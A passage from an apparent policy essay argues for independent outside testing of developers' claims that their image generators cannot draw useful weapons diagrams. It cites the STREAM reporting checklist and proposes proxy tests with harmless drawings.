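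Their main reply is that an independent body can see what the public cannot. This works only if that body can do more than read the company's report. Volkswagen manipulated the tests, so an inspector who relied on the company's results would have been deceived too. For an image generator, the body should make its own pictures, with and without safeguards, and have its own experts judge them. SecureBio did something similar for GPT-6.2's text answers when it ran its own tests on several versions of the model.

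The public would then have to trust the outside body, which is easier if it doesn't depend on the developer for money or future access. A government institute is less likely to depend on the developer and can more easily consult people with classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. But a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, so two bodies with different interests would be better than one.

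Another reply is that most of what outsiders need is not sensitive. Most items on the STREAM checklist, such as the number of questions or any dispute over the conclusions, would not help someone correct a diagram. The danger of publishing a few details is therefore a poor reason to leave out the rest, as OpenAI did with its image generators.

Outsiders can also use harmless drawings to test indirectly a developer's claim that its generator is too inaccurate to draw a useful weapons diagram. Anyone could ask the same generator to draw a piano action or the chambers of the heart. Accurate drawings would be a reason to ask the developer for better evidence, though they would not prove that the weapons diagrams were accurate too.
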